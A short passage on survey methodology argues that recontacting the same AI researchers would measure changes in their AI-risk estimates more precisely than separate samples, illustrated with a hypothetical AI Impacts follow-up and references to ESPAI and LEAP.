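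A recontact survey, which questions the same people again, would be a much better way to tell whether researchers' views have changed. Suppose AI Impacts wrote again to its respondents from December 2024 and 500 replied, of whom 50 had moved above a 10 percent risk and 25 had moved below it. The share above that line would have risen by 5 points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. With two separate samples of 500, the margin would be about 6 points, too wide to establish the same change. If AI Impacts also asked respondents whether and when they had first spoken publicly about the risk, the results would show how much of the public comment came from people whose estimates had not moved.

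ESPAI's earlier answers are too old for the survey to separate the effects of events in the summer and autumn of 2026 from those of the previous eighteen months. LEAP's panelists gave their estimates just before these events, so repeating that question in the autumn would have come closest to showing whether the warnings reflected a change of mind.
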